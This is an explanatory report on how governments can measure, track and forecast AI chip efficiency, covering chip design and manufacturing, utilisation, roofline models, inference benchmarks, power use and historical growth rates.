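# How governments can track and forecast changes in the efficiency of AI chips

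## What AI chips are and how they are made

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and nearly all other recent AI. Among the best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres. The computing power they supply, called "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can govern compute more easily than data or algorithms, because it comes from physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, and because very few firms make them. Export controls and thresholds on training runs rely on this, but they are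 designed around the hardware of a particular time, and the hardware changes every year.

### What an AI chip does

A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To process a text, the computer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and multiplies these lists by the weights, layer after layer. Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication, i.e. multiplying one grid of numbers by another.

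Suppose 1,024 tokens enter a layer together, each represented by 8,192 numbers, and the layer's weights form a grid of 8,192 by 8,192. Each number in the result takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer takes 2 × 1,024 × 8,192 × 8,192, or about 137 billion, operations. Engineers call each such operation on non-whole numbers a floating-point operation (FLOP), and they rate chips by how many they can do per second (FLOP/s). *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, gives a rate of about 989 trillion FLOP/s for the Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip still commonly used for comparison. At that rate, the layer takes about 0.14 milliseconds.

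An ordinary processor (a CPU) could do the same sums, but it works through its instructions largely one after another. The sums in a matrix multiplication are identical, predictable and independent of each other, so a designer can fill the silicon with small multipliers that all run at once. The designer can shrink each multiplier further by designing it for less precise numbers. In an early report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that these chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs.

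A chip's peak speed means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. The format also determines how precise the numbers are. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, gains more than that from the first halving. Nvidia lists a peak of 4 quadrillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit numbers. A higher figure of 50 quadrillion, for 4-bit inference, assumes that some of the numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them.

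Chips do this arithmetic for two purposes. In training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network, and the computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. For each token, the run through the layers takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives the usual formula, found in *Estimation*, the method notes to Epoch AI's database of AI models: training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

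Inference means running the finished network for its users. It needs only the first two of those six operations per parameter. While the network reads a user's prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory in many multiplications. But the network generates its answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chip has to fetch the weights again and does very little arithmetic with them. According to *What is your GPU* by imec, a Belgian research institute for chip technology, memory bandwidth limits this stage. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* gives the example of a network of 200 billion parameters in 16-bit format, spread over 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip has to read 12.5 gigabytes for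 every step, which takes about 10 milliseconds, and faster arithmetic would not shorten this. Operators reduce this inefficiency by answering many users at once, so that each chip reads its weights once for all of them.

An AI chip contains both arithmetic circuits and memory. The arithmetic circuits are on the logic die, a piece of silicon roughly the size of a large postage stamp. Rubin has two logic dies, with a total of 336 billion transistors according to Nvidia (2026). Next to the dies is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second on the specification page. Nvidia had promised up to 22 terabytes per second in an earlier technical account, which shows that announced figures can change before a product ships.

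The third part is the links to other chips. A network with a trillion parameters in 8-bit format takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least four Rubins just to hold it, and they have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Rubin's links carry 3 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is less than a sixth of what its memory delivers. Nvidia wires 72 GPUs together so that any one can reach any other. Google connects each TPU v5p chip only to its six nearest neighbours, which is cheaper and allows a single group of 8,960 chips.

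### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei all design AI chips, and most of these companies leave the manufacturing to others. Their engineers describe the logic of the circuit, simulate it, and use specialised software to translate it into a physical layout. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a leading design takes a year or longer. Designers also have to commit early to a process node, because the factory's design rules differ from node to node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "5 nanometres" that no longer matches any physical length on the chip. Google's TPU v6 uses a 5-nanometre process, and its successor uses a 3-nanometre one.

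The finished layout goes to a factory, usually one owned by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's manufacturing at advanced nodes. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all depend on it. Huawei uses a separate supply chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

The factory starts with a wafer, a very pure and smooth disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and a set of photomasks, plates that carry the circuit pattern like a stencil. Machines do almost all the work. They lay down a thin film of material, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, and project the pattern of a photomask onto it, a step called lithography. A developer fluid then removes part of the coating, an etching step removes the film wherever the coating is gone, and a wash removes the remaining coating. Other machines implant foreign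 atoms to change how parts of the silicon conduct electricity. The factory repeats this cycle with different patterns until the transistors are complete, then builds the metal wiring above them in much the same way. The process takes hundreds of steps, but each step treats the whole wafer at once, so trillions of transistors form together.

Factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to make the finest patterns on leading chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that use it. According to ASML, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 60,000 times per second and turns each into a plasma that gives off a burst of EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors made of more than 100 precise layers.

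A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies, and the manufacturer tests them. The share that works is called the yield. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They stack memory dies and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. TSMC places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, and joins everything into one unit. This process is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It is used because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. By the end of 2025, memory had grown to about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

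The sequence takes months and can involve shipping dies overseas. Epoch AI assumes that a factory makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. TSMC now makes Nvidia dies in Arizona, but Tom's Hardware reported in July 2026 that all of them still cross the Pacific for packaging.

Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into racks. Nvidia's current rack is about the size of a large refrigerator and holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. By the start of December 2026, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks of this generation a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a Korean news report from a company event. If all of them hold 72 GPUs, that is at least 72,000 GPUs a month and, at eight stacks per GPU, 576,000 stacks of HBM. The racks go into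 data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network connections. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for everything else in the building.

### Chips, peak performance and utilisation

A short identity connects these machines to the amount of AI work that anyone can do with them:

**usable compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation**

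Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. Multiplying the peak by utilisation gives the achieved FLOP/s, and multiplying that by the running time gives the total FLOP. Epoch AI uses this calculation to estimate the compute used in training runs that developers describe only in part. For example, OpenAI trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 model ImageGPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. If utilisation was 30%, the run took 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

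The 30% in that estimate is an assumption, and utilisation is usually the factor that outsiders know least about. Chips lose time while they wait for data from memory or from each other, and runs lose time when something fails and has to restart. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, but recent runs can fall well below this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on Nvidia's B300, a chip from the generation before Rubin, with a utilisation of 21% in steady operation and 18% once restarts are counted. The B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so each chip delivered about 405 trillion on average. An H100 at 40% utilisation delivers almost as much, about 396 trillion, although the B300's peak is 2.3 times as high. This is one run, and other developers may well get more out of the same hardware, but anyone who multiplied the number of chips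 by their peak and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated more than twice the compute this developer actually had.

The number of chips used in the largest training runs and the length of those runs have grown faster than the performance of each chip. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips per run has risen by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the runs by 1.53 and the performance of each chip by 1.41. Utilisation rose by perhaps 1.1 a year, though that estimate rests on only 22 models. A government that tracked only chip specifications would therefore have missed most of the growth in training compute.

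Because chips differ so much, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the American company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped had grown by about 65% in three months, while their total compute had doubled.

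Three things can cap the number of chips: the money to buy them, the electricity to run them, and the manufacturing capacity to make them. Whichever runs out first sets the number:

**number of chips = the smallest of (budget ÷ cost per chip), (available power ÷ power per chip) and (chips that manufacturers can deliver)**

A developer with a 100-megawatt site could power about 73,000 H100s, since each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. At the H100's release price of $34,000, and ignoring the cost of all other equipment, a budget of $1 billion would buy only 29,000 chips and leave more than half of the site's power unused. A budget of $5 billion would buy 147,000 chips, but the site could power only half of them. If suppliers had only 20,000 chips to sell, supply would be the limit under either budget.

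Which hardware improvement helps depends on the cap. The same site would hold only 40,000 Rubins, but their combined 16-bit peak would be about 2.2 times that of the 73,000 H100s, so performance per watt is what matters to a developer short of electricity. Performance per dollar matters to a developer short of money, and performance per wafer and per stack of memory matters where manufacturing is the limit. The factors also affect each other. If a chip has faster arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth, its peak is higher, but its utilisation falls in proportion on work limited by memory bandwidth, so usable compute doesn't change.

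A government that wants its rules to keep up with the hardware first has to notice changes in the peak of new chips, the utilisation developers reach and the three caps. It then has to forecast how far and how fast each change will go, since a new rule takes time to write and a new factory takes years to build. It also has to judge which changes would alter the supply of compute enough, and soon enough, to call for a different decision.

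## What "efficiency" means for an AI chip

Analysts use at least six measures of how good an AI chip is, and a new chip can double one of them while another stays the same. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, a comparison of eight accelerators by researchers at Harvard and Meta, list a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. The first figure is the chip's 8-bit peak, twice its 16-bit one. Together with a power rating of 700 watts, a release price of $34,000 and a logic die of about 814 square millimetres, these give:

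| Measure | What it means | H100 with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | operations per second if every arithmetic unit is always busy | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s |
| Energy efficiency | operations per joule, or equally FLOP/s per watt | 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar of chip spending | 58 billion FLOP/s per dollar |
| Performance per unit of silicon | FLOP/s per square millimetre of logic die | 2.4 trillion FLOP/s per mm² |
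| Memory bandwidth | bytes per second between memory and arithmetic units | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Achieved throughput | work actually done per second, in FLOP or in tokens | depends on the work |

The first four rows depend on the number format, so chips should be compared in the same format. At a 100-megawatt site, the lead of Rubins over H100s is 2.2 times with 16-bit numbers and nearly five times with 8-bit numbers. Even specialists mix formats, as Golden and colleagues do when they list the H100's 1,979 trillion in the same row as 197 trillion for Google's TPU v5e and 188 trillion for a chip from Groq, an American designer of inference chips. The TPU and Groq figures are both 16-bit. Using 16-bit figures throughout cuts the H100's lead over the TPU from ten times to five times.

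The same problem affects their comparison of performance per square millimetre of silicon. They calculate that Groq's chip achieves 0.11 times the H100's figure. A like-for-like comparison would give about 0.2, and some of the remaining gap comes from Groq's much older manufacturing process. This measure matters most to a country that can't get more wafers, because it determines how much compute each wafer yields.

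### The roofline model

A chip fetches numbers from memory and does arithmetic with them, and it can do both at the same time. Whichever takes longer sets the pace. Engineers express this with the roofline model:

**attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

"Operations per byte" measures how much arithmetic a workload does for each byte it moves. Attainable performance rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The H100 reaches its peak at about 590 operations per byte (1,979 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second).

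A model with 70 billion parameters in 8-bit format has 70 gigabytes of weights, which just fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To generate one token for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and do about 140 billion operations, or two per byte. At 3,350 gigabytes per second, the reading takes 20.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. So the H100 can't generate more than 48 tokens per second for this user, and its arithmetic units run at about 0.3% of their peak.

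Two other Nvidia chips of the same generation show how little arithmetic speed matters here. According to IFP, an American think tank, the H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and newer memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives it a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, which raises the ceiling to 69 tokens per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, has a bandwidth of about 4.0 terabytes per second and an 8-bit peak of about 296 trillion FLOP/s. That peak is roughly a seventh of the H100's, but the H20 has a higher ceiling than the H100, at 57 tokens per second.

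The H20 loses this advantage when many people use the model at once. One reading of the weights then serves all of them, so 20 users mean about 40 operations per byte. Ignoring everything except the weights, the three chips compare as follows:

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one user | 48 | 69 | 57 |
| Number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 295 | 206 | 37 |
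| Tokens per second for all users together, at most | 14,100 | 14,100 | 2,100 |
| Seconds to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

The H20 stays ahead of the H100 up to about 44 simultaneous users. Beyond that it falls behind, eventually by a factor of almost seven. It is also much slower at reading prompts, because that takes thousands of operations per byte. Training also takes many operations per byte, so the H20 is decent for inference but poor for training, and no single number can express both.

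The user counts in the table are too high, because the chip also has to store and re-read a record of each user's text so far, called the KV cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that an 8,000-token prompt produces about 280 megabytes of cache in Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model whose designers compressed the cache. At that rate, 295 users would need 83 gigabytes, but the 70-billion-parameter model leaves only 10 gigabytes free on an H100. Operators avoid this problem by spreading a model over several chips, and the links between the chips then become a third possible limit.

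Real systems also stay below the roofline. Epoch AI built a model of this kind for Nvidia's GB200 chips, in racks of 72, and fitted it to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds. These adjustments lowered the estimate for one rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The 30% includes time lost on links between chips, which the model did not treat separately. A single H100 would lose no time on such links, so it should exceed the 14 tokens per second that 30% of its bandwidth would imply.

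Software can improve a workload's position under the roofline. In chunked prefill, the chip processes one user's prompt while generating another user's answer, which keeps the arithmetic units busy during long reads from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip performs more operations for each byte of weights it reads. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding increases total throughput 1.6 to 2 times on the same hardware.

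### How far peak FLOP/s can be trusted

Some researchers argue that peak FLOP/s has become a bad measure of compute. Well-optimised workloads typically reach 35–50% of the peak and others as little as 10–20%, so most of the compute that analysts count goes unused. They also argue that chip designs have diversified so much that operations on different chips are no longer comparable.

Low utilisation distorts comparisons between chips only if it varies. If every chip reached 40% of its peak, a chip with twice the peak would still do twice the work. In practice, utilisation does vary. Meta reported 38–43% for the training of its Llama 3.1 model, while the B300 run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reached 21%. Software accounts for some of the variation. When Golden and colleagues switched off the standard optimisations on an H100, the time per token rose by up to 2.14 times. According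 to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Nvidia reported 2.7 times the throughput on one model after six months of software work on the same hardware. The peak is still useful because it sets the upper bound, but comparisons also need a measure of utilisation for a named workload at a named date.

The claim that operations are no longer comparable across chips seems weaker when applied to arithmetic. The usual example is the Korean company FuriosaAI, whose chip works on larger blocks of data than the grids a GPU multiplies. The chip may well do more arithmetic for each byte it moves, but a multiplication at a given precision is the same operation on both chips. The advantage would show up as higher utilisation or lower power use, both of which are measurable.

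Chips without HBM are harder to measure. Groq's chip keeps the weights in SRAM, a fast but bulky kind of memory on the logic die, so its HBM bandwidth is zero, and an analyst who adds up the HBM bandwidth of all chips sold would miss it. Golden and colleagues instead count the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the weights, which gives Groq's chip 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as the H100. This figure overstates what the chip can do, because it holds only 0.23 gigabytes. The 70-gigabyte model from the example would need more than 300 of them, all passing results to each other. In the study's calculations for a similar model, Groq's chip is among the best for generating tokens if communication is assumed to take no time, but not once communication time is included. For a chip like this, bandwidth is of little use as a measure without memory capacity and the speed of the links.

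FLOP/s is useless for measuring a chip with one model built into its circuits, such as those of the start-up Taalas. Such a chip doesn't fetch weights from memory and can't run a different model, so the only sensible measure is how many tokens per second it generates with the model it has. These chips are a niche product so far. For training on GPUs and TPUs, peak FLOP/s with a utilisation figure is still a reasonable measure. A different measure is needed mainly for inference.

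### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as their FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index expresses capacity in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the GB300, and keeps the workload fixed. The workload is agentic, meaning that an AI agent works through a long task in many steps, and the model must process a longer history at each step. The index distinguishes the number of requests per chip, the speed of each request, and the total tokens per chip, because an operator who raises the first usually lowers the second.

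The results show how much memory and links matter. Each GB300 chip has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Its memory bandwidth, 8 terabytes per second, is only 2.4 times the H100's, so bandwidth does not explain the difference either.

A rough calculation makes the figure of 25 more plausible. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters in 4-bit format, so its weights take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 gigabytes for users' caches, or 17.5 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves about 280 gigabytes per chip. Each GB300 has 16 times as much room for users, and each read of the weights can serve many more of them. This is an illustration, not Epoch AI's breakdown, but it shows how several moderate improvements can combine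 into a very large one.

Nvidia sells the same generation of chip in groups of eight (the B300) and in racks of 72 (the GB300), so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives the rack version about 1.9 times the capacity per chip. A government that recorded only the specifications of individual chips would see almost no difference between the two versions.

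The index is a model, so its results depend on the workload Epoch AI chose, and measurements suggest that they depend on it heavily. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an eight-chip H200 server when running DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), and up to 80 times when running Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). Much of the jump may be due to memory, since Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and eight H200s have 1,128. For a small model with short prompts, the ratio would probably be far lower than 15, and for training, the ratio of FLOP/s is likely to be a better guide than the index. The choice of measure also changes the apparent growth of the whole stock of chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) compares that growth with an increase of only 2.6× in 8-bit compute.

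### Benchmarks and who runs them

A benchmark runs a fixed workload on real hardware and measures the throughput, rather than estimating it with a model. The oldest large benchmark is MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Chip companies and their partners submit their own results, using software they have tuned for the test, so the results are closer to the best a chip can do than to what an ordinary customer gets. The companies also choose which tests to enter. The Decoder reported that only Nvidia submitted results for all the new models and scenarios in version 6.0 of the inference benchmark. Outsiders can't tell whether a result is missing because the chip does badly or because its maker had no engineers to spare.

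A headline figure can also leave out how slow the system was for each user. MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark published in November 2026, gives results for many numbers of simultaneous requests. Nexithon Technologies quotes two of these results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack system. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second and the first token usually came within 0.2 seconds, but the total was only 804. Both totals are correct for the same kind of system, yet the first is 61 times the second. One remedy is to report "goodput", the number of requests per second that finish within stated time limits.

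SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the research firm, not the chip vendors, runs the InferenceX tests, repeats them when the software changes, and publishes every script and log so that others with the same hardware can check the results. SemiAnalysis designed InferenceX partly in response to vendors who submit software built only for a benchmark. InferenceX reports tokens per second per chip and per megawatt, as well as joules and dollars per token. Since August 2026 it has included AgentX, a test introduced to imitate coding agents (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). AgentX replays the structure of recorded sessions (their lengths, pauses and branching into sub-agents) with synthetic text instead of users' own text.

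Even here vendors have some influence. Nvidia maintains the program that generates AgentX's requests, although the code is open. InferenceX also uses the best validated software for each chip, so its results partly reflect the work of software teams. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a snapshot from July 2026, the B300 produces 3% fewer tokens per second than the older B200 when each user of DeepSeek V4 Pro gets 75 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second per user, the B300 produces 64% more. The two chips ran different serving software in both tests, so it is hard to say how much of the reversal comes from the hardware.

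Adding prices makes the ranking even less stable. In the test at 75 tokens per second, AMD's MI355X produced 91 tokens per second per chip and the B200 produced 255. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) lists rental prices for both from the same month. At the cloud company Vultr, the AMD chip costs $2.59 an hour and the B200 $3.50, so the B200 delivers about twice as many tokens per dollar. But Oracle charges $14.00 for a B200, and compared with that, the AMD chip at Vultr delivers almost twice as many tokens per dollar. Signal65 concludes that the AMD chip is 39.6% cheaper on average, but its two averages cover different sets of cloud companies. At Vultr, the AMD chip is 26% cheaper. Anyone reporting price-performance needs to state whose price they used and whether it is for buying or renting.

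The biggest weakness of these benchmarks for a government may be their coverage. InferenceX tests chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none from Huawei or any other Chinese company. Golden and colleagues note that MLPerf offers little support for specialised accelerators. The British government's research agency ARIA has funded an alternative by researchers in Edinburgh and London, described in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026). It covers Nvidia and AMD as well as less common chips from Tenstorrent and Cerebras, but it doesn't cover Chinese chips either.

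### Measured power

Energy efficiency on a specification sheet is peak FLOP/s divided by the power rating, but a real workload may not reach that peak or draw that much power. Golden and colleagues measured how much power six kinds of chip draw while running a model with 8 billion parameters. All six drew 75–100% of their rated power while processing the prompt. When they generated tokens, Nvidia's chips fell to about 50–60%, AMD's MI300 to 80% and SambaNova's chip to 75%. The Cerebras system, a single chip the size of a whole wafer, stayed at 100%.

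In the earlier example, an H100 running at its rated efficiency would use 0.05 joules for the 140 billion operations behind one token. If it draws 55% of its 700 watts and generates 48 tokens per second for a single user, it uses about 8 joules per token, or 160 times as much. Serving many users at once removes most of that difference, so the energy used per token depends at least as much on how heavily the operator uses the chip as on its rated efficiency.

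Idle power has a similar effect. The study found that idle Nvidia and AMD chips draw about 20% of their rated power, Intel's Gaudi 30%, SambaNova's chip 40% and the Cerebras system 80%. It estimated that the Cerebras system must be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s. The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers read GPU power from the chips' own sensors but measured Cerebras and SambaNova at the whole system's power supply, which probably includes equipment that the GPU readings leave out. They also had to use an older generation of SambaNova's hardware. The published formula for the energy of moving data divides power by time instead of multiplying them, so the study's very large estimates of Cerebras's advantage in communication need checking before anyone relies on them.

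The study also shows how much work it can take to turn a chip's specified performance into usable compute. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq hardware took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers compiled by hand worked. Few outsiders could repeat such tests on every new design. Some commercial benchmarks have begun to measure power directly. One, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a set speed. TEAS does not yet include measured energy, though its developers plan to add it.

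## How fast AI chips have improved

Estimates of the yearly growth in AI chip performance run from about 35% to more than 60%, and much of the difference comes from what each analyst chose to measure. The usual method is to plot chips by release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth forms a straight line, and to fit the line that lies closest to the points. Researchers often report the slope as a doubling time, which converts to a yearly rate as follows:

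**growth per year = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time in years) − 1**

A doubling time of two years therefore means growth of 41% a year, and three years means 26%.

### Performance, memory and power

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators that researchers used in notable AI experiments between 2010 and 2023. Peak performance with 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, energy efficiency every 3 years, and memory capacity and bandwidth only about every 4 years. To see how much these results depended on which chips were in the sample, Epoch AI refitted the trends to 1,000 random resamples of the data. In 90% of the resamples, the doubling time was between 2.1 and 2.6 years for performance and between 3 and 5 years for memory bandwidth.

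These rates leave out probably the largest single gain of the period, which came from using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers and adding tensor cores to the chips. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small grids of numbers directly. With both changes, the accelerators ran on average about 8 times as fast as in their own 32-bit mode, and the H100 ran about 15 times as fast. An eightfold gain equals seven years of growth at the 32-bit rate. Epoch AI reported the gain separately because only eight chips in the sample had a 16-bit tensor figure, too few for a trend line.

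*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) includes tensor cores in the trend. It covers only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the mid-2000s to 2025, and finds that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit performance every 1.67 years. Some earlier studies had found 16-bit rates 26 to 37 percentage points lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that those studies gave too much weight to seldom-used chips and wrongly separated tensor operations from ordinary ones. Their approach seems right for measuring what Nvidia's customers gained over the whole period. But the introduction of tensor cores in 2017 was a one-time jump, and the rate is a poor guide to future progress because a line fitted across that jump is steeper than one that starts after it.

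They make a similar complaint about "Huang's law", a widely quoted estimate of GPU progress. The estimate mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement, and designers can't keep halving the number of bits.

Growth estimates also depend on whether the sample contains all chips or only the best. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten most powerful when they started up. In these systems, 16-bit performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, compared with 1.38 for AI chips in general, probably because the builders bought leading chips rather than average ones. Performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because the chips became more efficient.

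The three studies compare as follows, in growth per year:

| | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, mid-2000s–2025 | Leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip, 32-bit | 35% | 51% | – |
| Performance per chip, 16-bit | – | 62% | 60% |
| Memory bandwidth | 18% | about 23% | – |
| Performance per watt | 26% (32-bit) | roughly 55%, implied (16-bit) | 34% |
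| Performance per dollar | 39% (32-bit) | roughly 40%, implied (16-bit) | roughly 30%, implied |

The implied figures come from dividing one published rate by another. For example, Nvidia's release prices rose 15% a year, doubling every 5.03 years, and 1.62 ÷ 1.15 is about 1.4. The results are approximate because the researchers fitted each trend separately and the samples may differ.

All the studies that cover memory found that it improves much more slowly than arithmetic. At the rates for Nvidia's GPUs, the number of operations a workload must do per byte to reach a chip's peak FLOP/s doubles about every 2.5 years. A trend in peak FLOP/s therefore increasingly overstates what developers gain, unless they find ways to do more arithmetic with each byte.

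### Performance per dollar

The 39% figure in the 2023 study is based on 33 chips. Epoch AI used inflation-adjusted release prices where it could find them. Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, were only available for rent, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from Google Cloud's rental prices on one day in July 2023, assuming that the cloud company made a 40% profit. Each chip model counted once, regardless of sales. A gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, ranked best because the comparison used 32-bit numbers, which excluded the tensor cores that make AI chips worth their price.

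A newer estimate from Epoch AI, current in November 2026, is 49% a year. It covers 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, and it weights them by sales:

**performance per dollar in a quarter = combined performance of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them**

The prices are estimates of what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45% a year rather than 49%. The 90% confidence interval for the 49% estimate runs from 36% to 66%. The older study's estimate of 39% has an interval of 27% to 54%, converted to yearly growth. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

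Differences in method could also produce this gap, such as the choice of whose price to count. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell their chips, so Epoch AI used market prices for them. Google and Amazon mostly kept theirs, so it used what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is only about $4,000 for a TPU v6e. At that price, the TPU gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, although an outside buyer would have had to pay more. The choice of price affects the level of performance per dollar more than its trend. From the first quarter to the last, the average rose by a factor of 2.5 for all chips and 2.8 for Nvidia's main chips alone.

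The number format matters more. Epoch AI measured performance in Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. US export controls also use this measure. A chip has the same TPP in every format if halving the bits exactly doubles its speed, but some chips speed up by more than that, so their TPP is higher in formats with fewer bits. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. Measured in 8-bit FLOP/s, it would offer only 1.5 times as much, because it is 2.5 times as fast and Epoch AI estimates its price at $43,000, compared with $26,000 for the H100. The rest of the gain probably comes from the GB300's especially fast 4-bit arithmetic.

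This choice accounts for most of the gap between the two studies. If the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed, the same fit to the same twelve quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The higher rate is reasonable for a developer who runs models in 4-bit format. For training, which often needs more precise numbers, 40% is probably more accurate.

### Gains that come in spurts

Neither rate describes a typical year. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. A chip's design is fixed once it goes on sale, so the average changes mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, had no recorded sales in the third quarter of 2024 but made up 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

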